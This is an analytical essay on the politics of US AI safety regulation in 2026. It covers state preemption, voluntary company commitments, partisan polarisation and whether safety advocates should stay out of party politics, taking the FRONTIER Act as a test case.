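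The most disputed part of the draft was preemption, which would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies develop AI models, though states could still regulate how people use them. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, said this would turn a floor for state laws into a federal ceiling (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). Fiefia and 202 other state lawmakers also objected. Supporters can reply that companies should not have to follow fifty sets of rules and that a model's most serious dangers cross state borders. Fiefia himself accepts that catastrophic risks are a federal matter.

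After the election, Trahan changed the preemption clause. Under her outline of 19 November, states could keep laws stricter than the federal one, and only weaker laws would be preempted. This may win her support from Democrats and safety groups, but it removes much of what the industry wanted in exchange for new duties. Lau and colleagues report that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him. The bill, which began with authors from both parties, could therefore become a Democratic one.

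### Voluntary promises

While Congress was negotiating, the president and the companies made their own arrangements. In June Trump signed an order setting up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models. In September he and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed an accord that relies largely on internal and external auditors to assess safety. The Associated Press notes that the accord is voluntary but leaves room for future regulation.

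Voluntary measures have some value because companies can adopt them immediately, and published promises give journalists and customers something to check. But a promise is weakest when keeping it becomes expensive. For instance, an audit might delay one company's product when a rival is about to release its own, whereas a legal duty to audit would bind both companies.

Party division can't be the main reason for relying on companies' promises, because the Biden administration relied on them too. In July 2023 it obtained voluntary safety commitments from seven leading AI companies. Three months later Biden issued an order that required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, as Republicans had promised in their platform.

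Even that reversal was incomplete. Politicians can reject an opponent's policy and still use the technical work behind it. The institute that Biden's Commerce Department created to test AI models survived under a new name, and it still has agreements to work with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Biden's order applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and the same threshold later appeared in California's law, in Fiefia's Republican bill and in the FRONTIER Act.

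### What party division explains

Democrats and Republicans mostly had no chance to line up against each other on AI bills in 2026, which suggests that party division was not the main obstacle. Representative Sam Liccardo, a Democrat from Silicon Valley, said in September that he had not yet seen a serious AI bill reach the House floor. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found that neither party had united behind a plan, and that Republican senators had barely discussed AI regulation at their weekly policy lunch.

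Several AI bills have failed because of disputes within a party. John Kennedy, a Republican senator from Louisiana, asked the Senate for unanimous consent to pass a bill requiring an emergency "kill switch" in advanced AI models. A single objection defeats such a request, and Rand Paul, a Republican from Kentucky, objected (Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026)). In 2024 California's Democratic legislature passed a safety bill stricter than the current law, but the Democratic governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed it.

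Lobbying probably contributed to that veto, since many AI companies and investors had campaigned against the bill. It may also have influenced Congress. The Los Angeles Times' *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026) blames both money and Trump for the lack of progress there. But companies want different things, and some asked for regulation. Industry opposition alone can't explain why the White House fought a bill in Utah whose core duties resembled those already in force in California.

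Technical uncertainty would be a problem for a government of any party. The Senate negotiators wanted companies to take reasonable precautions, but Reuters could not establish what would count as "reasonable" (*US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*, 2026). Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that checks prescriptions. Kennedy's bill was meant for advanced models, but a careless definition could easily cover too much.

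Rivalry with China is a common argument against strict rules. Speaker Johnson rejected a moratorium, saying the country would "lose our edge to China". But the rivalry also leads to support for restrictions. In November 2026 both Johnson and the House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, backed new limits on selling advanced AI chips to China, even though the Trump administration had approved such sales. Concern about China seems to affect which rules Congress favours more than whether it can agree on any.

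AI regulation can be delayed by a year or more even without American party politics, as it was in the European Union. The EU's AI Act imposes duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. Most of these duties were due to start in August 2026, and those for AI built into regulated products in August 2027. In July 2026 the EU postponed the first group to December 2027 and the second to August 2028. The technical standards that companies needed to comply were late, and businesses and several governments had complained about the cost.

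Lobbying, unfinished technical work and worries about competitiveness are therefore enough to delay AI rules. European politics has its own divisions between left and right, so the case is not free of party conflict. The EU also postponed duties in a law it had already passed, and its separate rules for makers of the most powerful general-purpose models had begun to apply in August 2025. The United States has no comparable federal law.

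Party division is a more plausible explanation than the other causes for some features of American policy. Lobbying and technical doubt would have given any president reasons to amend Biden's order, but the Republican platform promised to repeal it. Division may also explain why the three states that have passed frontier safety laws so far are all controlled by Democrats. However, three states are a small sample, and two of them also contain many of the country's technology and finance companies.

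Polarisation may affect Congress most through distrust of whoever would enforce a law. Under preemption, Democrats would give up state laws that their own party passed in return for a federal regulator that Trump would oversee. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, opposed preemption if the federal standard was too weak, and poor enforcement would weaken any standard. Republicans could face the same problem under a Democratic president. The parties could therefore fail to make a deal even if they agreed about the danger and most of the rules.

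Trump's opposition made a deal harder still, but it is only partly evidence of polarisation. A president can oppose a policy for his own reasons, and the leader of his party in the Senate was helping to write the bill. Polarisation matters if Republicans who favour a law keep quiet because opposing Trump would look like joining the Democrats. Some have spoken up anyway. Tillis, who cast the only vote to keep the ban on state laws in 2025, rejected the word "hoax" in September 2026, but he was retiring and did not face a primary. He still wanted the industry to start by regulating itself.

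### Prospects in the new Congress

The election of November 2026 gave Democrats at least 259 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate. If every Democrat supported a safety bill, they would still need four Republican senators to end debate. If Trump vetoed the bill and everyone voted, an override would need 31 House Republicans, about a sixth of them, and 11 Republican senators, a quarter of them. That is far more than the dozen or so lawmakers who publicly took the risks seriously after his "hoax" posts.

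Much therefore depends on Trump. Before the election he promised to be "Mr. Veto" if Democrats won, according to Newsweek's *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*. Days after it, he told CBS that he didn't mind "guardrails" and was open to working with Democrats, as long as the rules did not put the country behind China (*Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026)). Senator Bernie Sanders thinks Trump can still be persuaded, saying that he "changes his mind every day" (McQue (2026), *Regulating AI will being a top priority for congressional Democrats*). Such changes would also make any agreement with him hard to rely on.

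Democrats still disagree about which rules they want and who in Congress should be in charge. Senator John Hickenlooper of Colorado proposed a special committee on AI and told his party that it had a "two-year audition" before the presidential election. Competitive pressure of this kind produced the clean air law of 1970, but it could equally tempt Democrats to pass a bill they expect Trump to veto and then campaign on the veto.

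Congress looks more likely to pass a narrow AI law than a broad one. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists several proposals with support in both parties, including rules for frontier models and emergency shutdowns. On a related subject, senators from both parties voted 73 to 25 in November to advance a bill on federal permits that includes protection from data centres' electricity costs. In the House, more than two dozen members from both parties have formed a caucus on AI safety and innovation.

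Basu was more pessimistic in September and thought the divide would probably prevent agreement on federal regulation until early 2029, whoever controlled Congress. Nobody on a December panel about preemption expected a comprehensive law within a year either, though the panel included a Republican legislator, an industry lobbyist and a privacy campaigner.

The states may therefore move first again. Democrats now hold 30 governorships and gained full control of six more state governments in November, which makes further safety laws likely in states they run. Fiefia's next attempt in Utah will be better evidence about party division, because the White House will have to decide whether to oppose him again after Trump's remark about guardrails.

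## Whether advocates of AI safety should keep out of party politics

In the new Congress, a law on frontier AI will need Republican votes in the Senate and probably Trump's signature, but most of the lawmakers pressing for such a law are Democrats. People who campaign for these laws disagree about how closely to work with either party. Much of their argument takes place on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, two discussion sites popular with people who worry about losing control of AI.

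The case for keeping out of party politics has four premises:

1. AI risk does not yet belong to one party.
2. If people come to associate it with one party, the other will turn against it.
3. Opposition from a whole party makes adequate and lasting rules less likely.
4. Advocates can stay out of party politics at an acceptable cost.

Few people argue that AI safety advocates should avoid politics altogether. *AI Safety Can’t Afford a Second Cause*, a LessWrong essay, warns against becoming one party's cause but rejects avoiding politics entirely, since advocates are asking governments to regulate some of the world's richest companies. It criticises "hobby politics", meaning public opinions on subjects such as housing or the Middle East that have no bearing on AI law. In its example, an astronomer finds an asteroid with a 50% chance of hitting Earth but posts about zoning reform between television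 appearances, so her audience might reasonably wonder how worried she is.

The essay recommends that safety organisations endorse no candidates, except perhaps on AI safety grounds, and that their best-known members keep their views on other causes private. It also recommends cultivating advocates on both the left and the right. Some contributors to the Effective Altruism Forum would go further and distance AI safety from the AI ethics movement, because they think conservatives associate AI ethics with the left.

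### Whether AI risk still belongs to neither party

Polls mostly support the claim that voters are not firmly divided by party on the danger of AI. *Support for AI Development* (2024), which tracks American opinion daily, found that average Republican support for developing AI passed Democratic support in December 2024, the month after Republicans won the presidency and both chambers of Congress. It suggests that people may be more willing to back a powerful technology when their own party controls the government. If so, the party gap could reverse again whatever safety advocates do.

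Lawmakers may be dividing along party lines for other reasons. For *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff surveyed 129 state legislators and studied how Idaho, Colorado and Illinois passed AI laws between 2019 and 2022. They identify four things that can cause party conflict: how people define the problem, what kind of rule they propose, who campaigns for it, and which existing policy area it falls into. Early AI laws often won support from both parties because none of these was settled. Supporters could also choose a favourable policy area, which the researchers call "subsystem shopping". For example, a bill on AI in disaster planning is likely to cause less party conflict than one on AI in policing.

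Cooperation became harder as lobbying grew more coordinated, AI became tied to subjects on which the parties already disagreed, and mild early measures gave way to stronger ones. The study is limited because only about 2% of the legislators invited to its survey took part, and it covered only laws that passed. Even so, it suggests that however carefully neutral advocates choose their words and allies, many Republicans will dislike mandatory audits simply because they are a stronger form of regulation than a study group.

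### Whether one party's support repels the other

In a LessWrong post of 30 November, *AI safety has been getting polarization wrong*, garrison (2026) argued that partisan support does little harm to a popular cause, because a politician who embraces it looks better without making the cause look worse. According to the post, Trump backed down over tariffs and the federal operation in Minneapolis, both unpopular, under intense partisan criticism. Republican attacks on President Biden's unpopular border policy did not make him want a looser one. When Bernie Sanders came out against Flock cameras, which read car number plates, many right-wing users of X said they disliked him but agreed.

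These examples show that partisan criticism doesn't always harden the other side's position, but they are weaker evidence about AI. Trump's tariffs also alarmed investors, and bond prices fell sharply in April 2025 before he suspended many of the tariffs. Investors would probably oppose a pause on AI, since it could hurt technology shares. The post itself says it would be "exceedingly difficult" to get Trump to do something he thinks is bad for the stock market. The replies to Sanders came from people who chose to comment, so they may not represent Republicans in general. And no president was telling Republicans that concern about surveillance cameras was a hoax.

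Researchers could test the disagreement directly by describing the same AI safety law to everyone, but telling some people, chosen at random, that Democrats support it and others that Republicans do. No such experiment appears to have been published, and the closest evidence comes from other topics.

Ma and Miles (2025) ran two survey experiments on an imaginary American trade agreement and randomly varied the parties' positions on it. People were significantly less likely to support the agreement if their own party opposed it or the other party supported it. Merkley and Stecula's climate experiment found a similar reaction among Republicans who saw Democrats endorse climate science. Both results support the fear that one party's backing puts off the other's voters. But respondents had probably thought little about an imaginary trade deal, which makes them easier to sway than voters who have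 followed AI news for months. Still, most voters know little about how AI works, so they may rely on party cues even when they care a lot about it.

Robison's *Partisan Influence in Suspicious Times* found in three survey experiments that people followed their party much less when they learned that lobbyists and campaign donors had influenced its position. Advocates could therefore weaken Trump's influence on opinion about AI by drawing attention to the technology investors who fund Republicans. Their opponents could likewise point out that people who made their money at Anthropic fund the campaign for regulation.

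A few studies combine AI with party or identity, but they don't test how a party's endorsement of an AI rule affects support for it. *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024) told some respondents about deceptive uses of AI by Democratic candidates and others about deceptive uses by Republicans, to see whether people play down such behaviour by their own side. It also asked whether governments should ban the development of powerful AI for now, but the experiment linked the parties to misuse of AI, not to a proposed rule. *Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization*, an experiment registered to run from August to November 2026, asks people to reflect on different parts of their identity, such as their economic position, and then divide $100 among four organisations that deal with different consequences of AI. It may show which framings change people's priorities, but not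 whether a Democratic endorsement drives Republicans away.

Surveys that leave out party labels find a good deal of agreement. In a University of Maryland survey, 75% of Republicans and 77% of Democrats supported an international treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without human control, after considering arguments for and against it. The Institute for Family Studies' *Trump Voters in Red States Oppose AI Accelerationism* reports that voters agreed more strongly with statements about AI by Pope Leo XIV and Senator Josh Hawley than with one by Marc Andreessen. The statements differed in content as well as author, so the comparison can't show whether conservatives preferred the speakers or what they said. It still suggests that advocates can make a case for regulation that conservatives accept.

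A party endorsement could also repel a fair number of people without making a popular law unpopular among Republicans. In an AI Policy Institute poll described in the Star-Telegram's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?*, 64% of Republicans and 76% of Democrats wanted a formal government review of the most advanced models before release. Republican support could fall by 13 points and still be a majority, although the institute campaigns for caution, so its figure may be high. Republican senators will also worry more about primary voters than about Republicans as a whole.

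### Whether rules can last without both parties

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan overstated the need for bipartisanship when they published their draft AI law in June, writing that policy for such a technology can only be "built to last if it’s written by both parties" (quoted in DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, 2026). The Affordable Care Act passed in 2010 without any Republican votes and survived a Republican attempt to repeal it in 2017. However, it gave millions of people health insurance they did not want to lose. Voters would not notice losing audits of AI companies, so a future Congress could repeal an audit requirement more easily.

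Some people in the forum debate argue that fear of partisanship rests on a mistaken view of climate change. They say that most countries accept the need to act, and that climate policy has advanced even where parties fight over it. American experience gives them some support, since Democrats passed the largest climate spending programme in the country's history in 2022 without any Republican votes. But Republicans ended or cut many of the programme's tax credits in 2025, with no Democrats voting in favour.

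Democrats could pass that programme alone because it consisted mainly of taxes and spending, which the Senate can approve by a simple majority under a special budget procedure. A duty to audit AI models or report accidents would generally not qualify. Clean energy also spread partly because solar panels and batteries became cheap enough to sell without government support. AI safety measures could spread the same way if companies find ones that cost little and improve their products. If safety requires a company to delay a profitable model, the government will have to compel the delay, and opposition from one party will matter much more.

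Advocates can also pursue state laws. Partisan conflict over guns has left some US states with strict laws and others with loose ones, and a buyer can sometimes avoid a strict law by crossing a state border. AI is different because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters in California, so one Democratic state can regulate several of the most important developers. Advocates who expect deadlock in Washington could reasonably concentrate there. But federal preemption would remove this option, and California can't negotiate a treaty with China.

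### Whether advocates can stay out, and what it costs

Opponents can politicise an issue whatever its advocates do. Trump tied the September warnings to the Democrats even though the warnings came from a researcher and company executives. *AI Safety Can’t Afford a Second Cause* accepts that opponents will try to do this. It describes how the fossil fuel industry presented climate change as a left-wing cause, and argues that activists made this easier by campaigning on many unrelated issues. On this view, keeping to one issue can make such attacks less believable, though it can't prevent them.

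Ordinary cooperation with a government can also look partisan. Advocates who worked with the Biden administration on AI policy dealt with the government in power, as a neutral group would, but Republicans came to see the resulting executive order as a Democratic policy. A group that advises every administration may therefore seem partisan to each new one, unless it also keeps in touch with the party out of power.

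Keeping out of party politics also has disadvantages. *Politics is an EA blindspot*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the movement's non-partisan habits keep people from saying what they think about the politicians with the most influence over AI. As a result, it argues, researchers avoid political questions, newcomers conclude that politics is unimportant, and organisations fail to anticipate major changes, such as the Trump administration's cuts to foreign aid. The essay says these cuts surprised most people in the movement despite their large effect on global health. Advocates who avoid campaigns also miss a common way into government jobs.

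Even this essay recommends that most people in the movement stay non-partisan. It also recommends that some work openly as Democrats and others as Republicans, much as large companies fund both parties. American law bars tax-exempt charities from supporting or opposing candidates, but a charity can brief both parties and leave campaigning to a separate political committee.

Others want a closer alliance with the left. One commenter on *AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause* argues that wariness of the left led safety-minded people to join AI companies instead of opposing them from outside, and that the companies then raced each other. Someone objects in reply that much of the left thinks AI is a scam and so rejects the claim that it will transform the world, and points to worried Republicans such as Hawley, Marsha Blackburn and Ron DeSantis. The reply is right that the left and the safety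 movement often have different concerns, but by September 2026 the difference was smaller among politicians. Sanders and Greg Casar, for instance, backed a ban on superintelligence.

Another commenter questions the asteroid comparison by pointing to Richard Stallman, a free-software campaigner who posts constantly about many causes. Nobody doubts that he takes climate change seriously. This shows that a person can have several causes and still seem sincere, but not that he persuades people who dislike his other opinions, which is the essay's main concern.

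### Three strategies for the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act is a useful test because it began with support from both parties. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. In the sponsors' joint statement, Congressman Jay Obernolte, whose office published it, promised clear rules for developers and continued American leadership, while Trahan spoke of public confidence that companies were building powerful models responsibly. Each defended the bill in terms likely to appeal to their own party. The Alliance for a Better Future, a socially conservative group, called the bill "a serious step forward", according to Capitol Releases.

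By December, Trahan's changes to the bill were straining that partnership. Lau and colleagues report that her version would soften preemption and require audits and disclosures when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. In November, Obernolte still hoped to pass the summer's AI legislation before Democrats take control of the House on 3 January, according to Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026).

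If the bill has to wait for the new Congress, it will need votes from at least four Republican senators and Trump's signature. The table compares how three strategies might win them.

| | Strict neutrality | Parallel outreach | Alliance with Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
| What advocates do | Give evidence to any lawmaker and support no candidates | Support conservative and liberal groups that each make their own case | Help Democrats write a strong bill and campaign on it |
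| How they might win Republican senators | By being trusted sources of information | By giving them conservative allies | By making opposition unpopular |
| How they might win Trump's signature | By persuading his officials | Through people he already trusts | By making a veto costly |
| Main danger | Having too little influence | Spending heavily without winning Republican champions | Giving Republicans a reason to refuse |

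Outreach to both parties has had mixed results so far. UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham* notes that the Democrats backed by Public First did better in the midterms than the Republicans it backed. The winners included Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, Democrats who had led work on major state AI laws, according to NDTV Profit. Even-handed spending therefore brought the movement more experienced allies among Democrats than among Republicans.

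Republicans willing to sponsor a bill have been easier to find. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, wrote the AI Kill Switch Act with Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. The bill would let the Homeland Security Department order companies to slow or shut down the most powerful AI systems in an emergency. Lieu has since won the fourth-highest post among House Democrats, as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports, and Moran is a co-chair of the new House caucus on AI safety. The bill therefore has an influential Democratic backer while remaining bipartisan.

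The choice between an alliance and parallel outreach depends mainly on whether one party's support repels the other. Suppose parallel outreach gives advocates a 40% chance of winning the four senators and, if they succeed, a 50% chance that Trump signs, so the bill has a 20% chance of becoming law. Suppose also that an alliance with Democrats puts more pressure on Trump and raises the chance that he signs to 60%. If Republican senators don't mind the alliance, the bill's chance rises to 24%. But if the alliance cuts the chance of winning the senators to 30%, the bill's chance falls to 18%. The alliance is worse than parallel outreach if it lowers the chance of winning the senators below about 33%.

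These numbers are invented, but they show how a small reaction among a few Republicans could outweigh a real gain in public pressure. The other premises matter less for this choice. The bill needs Republican votes whether or not bipartisan laws last longer, and its chances depend more on how those senators will react than on which party voters associate with AI today. What advocates lose by staying out matters more when they choose between neutrality and parallel outreach. If Republicans see any political spending as a Democratic plot, advocates lose less by staying neutral and take less risk. Otherwise, they give up a chance to find conservative allies.

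On present evidence, parallel outreach looks like the best strategy for this bill. The experiments on trade and climate suggest that support from the other party repels people, and the bill can't pass if it loses many Republicans. The disagreement with garrison is also smaller than it first appears, because the post recommends funding right-wing groups too. Its main advice is to make AI risk more prominent with help from anyone who has a large audience, partisan or not. Advocates can do much of that through conservative speakers.

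An experiment could change this judgement. Researchers could randomly assign Republicans to be told that Democrats support the FRONTIER Act, that members of both parties do, or nothing about its supporters, and then ask for their views on the bill. If 64% of those told nothing about its supporters backed the bill, about 1,500 people in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting a drop of 5 percentage points. The researchers could also ask beforehand how much each person cares about AI, as *Does Issue Importance Attenuate Partisan Cue-Taking?* did for other issues when it studied Trump's influence. If Democratic support had little effect on the Republicans who care most about AI, a campaign led by Democrats would look much less risky.
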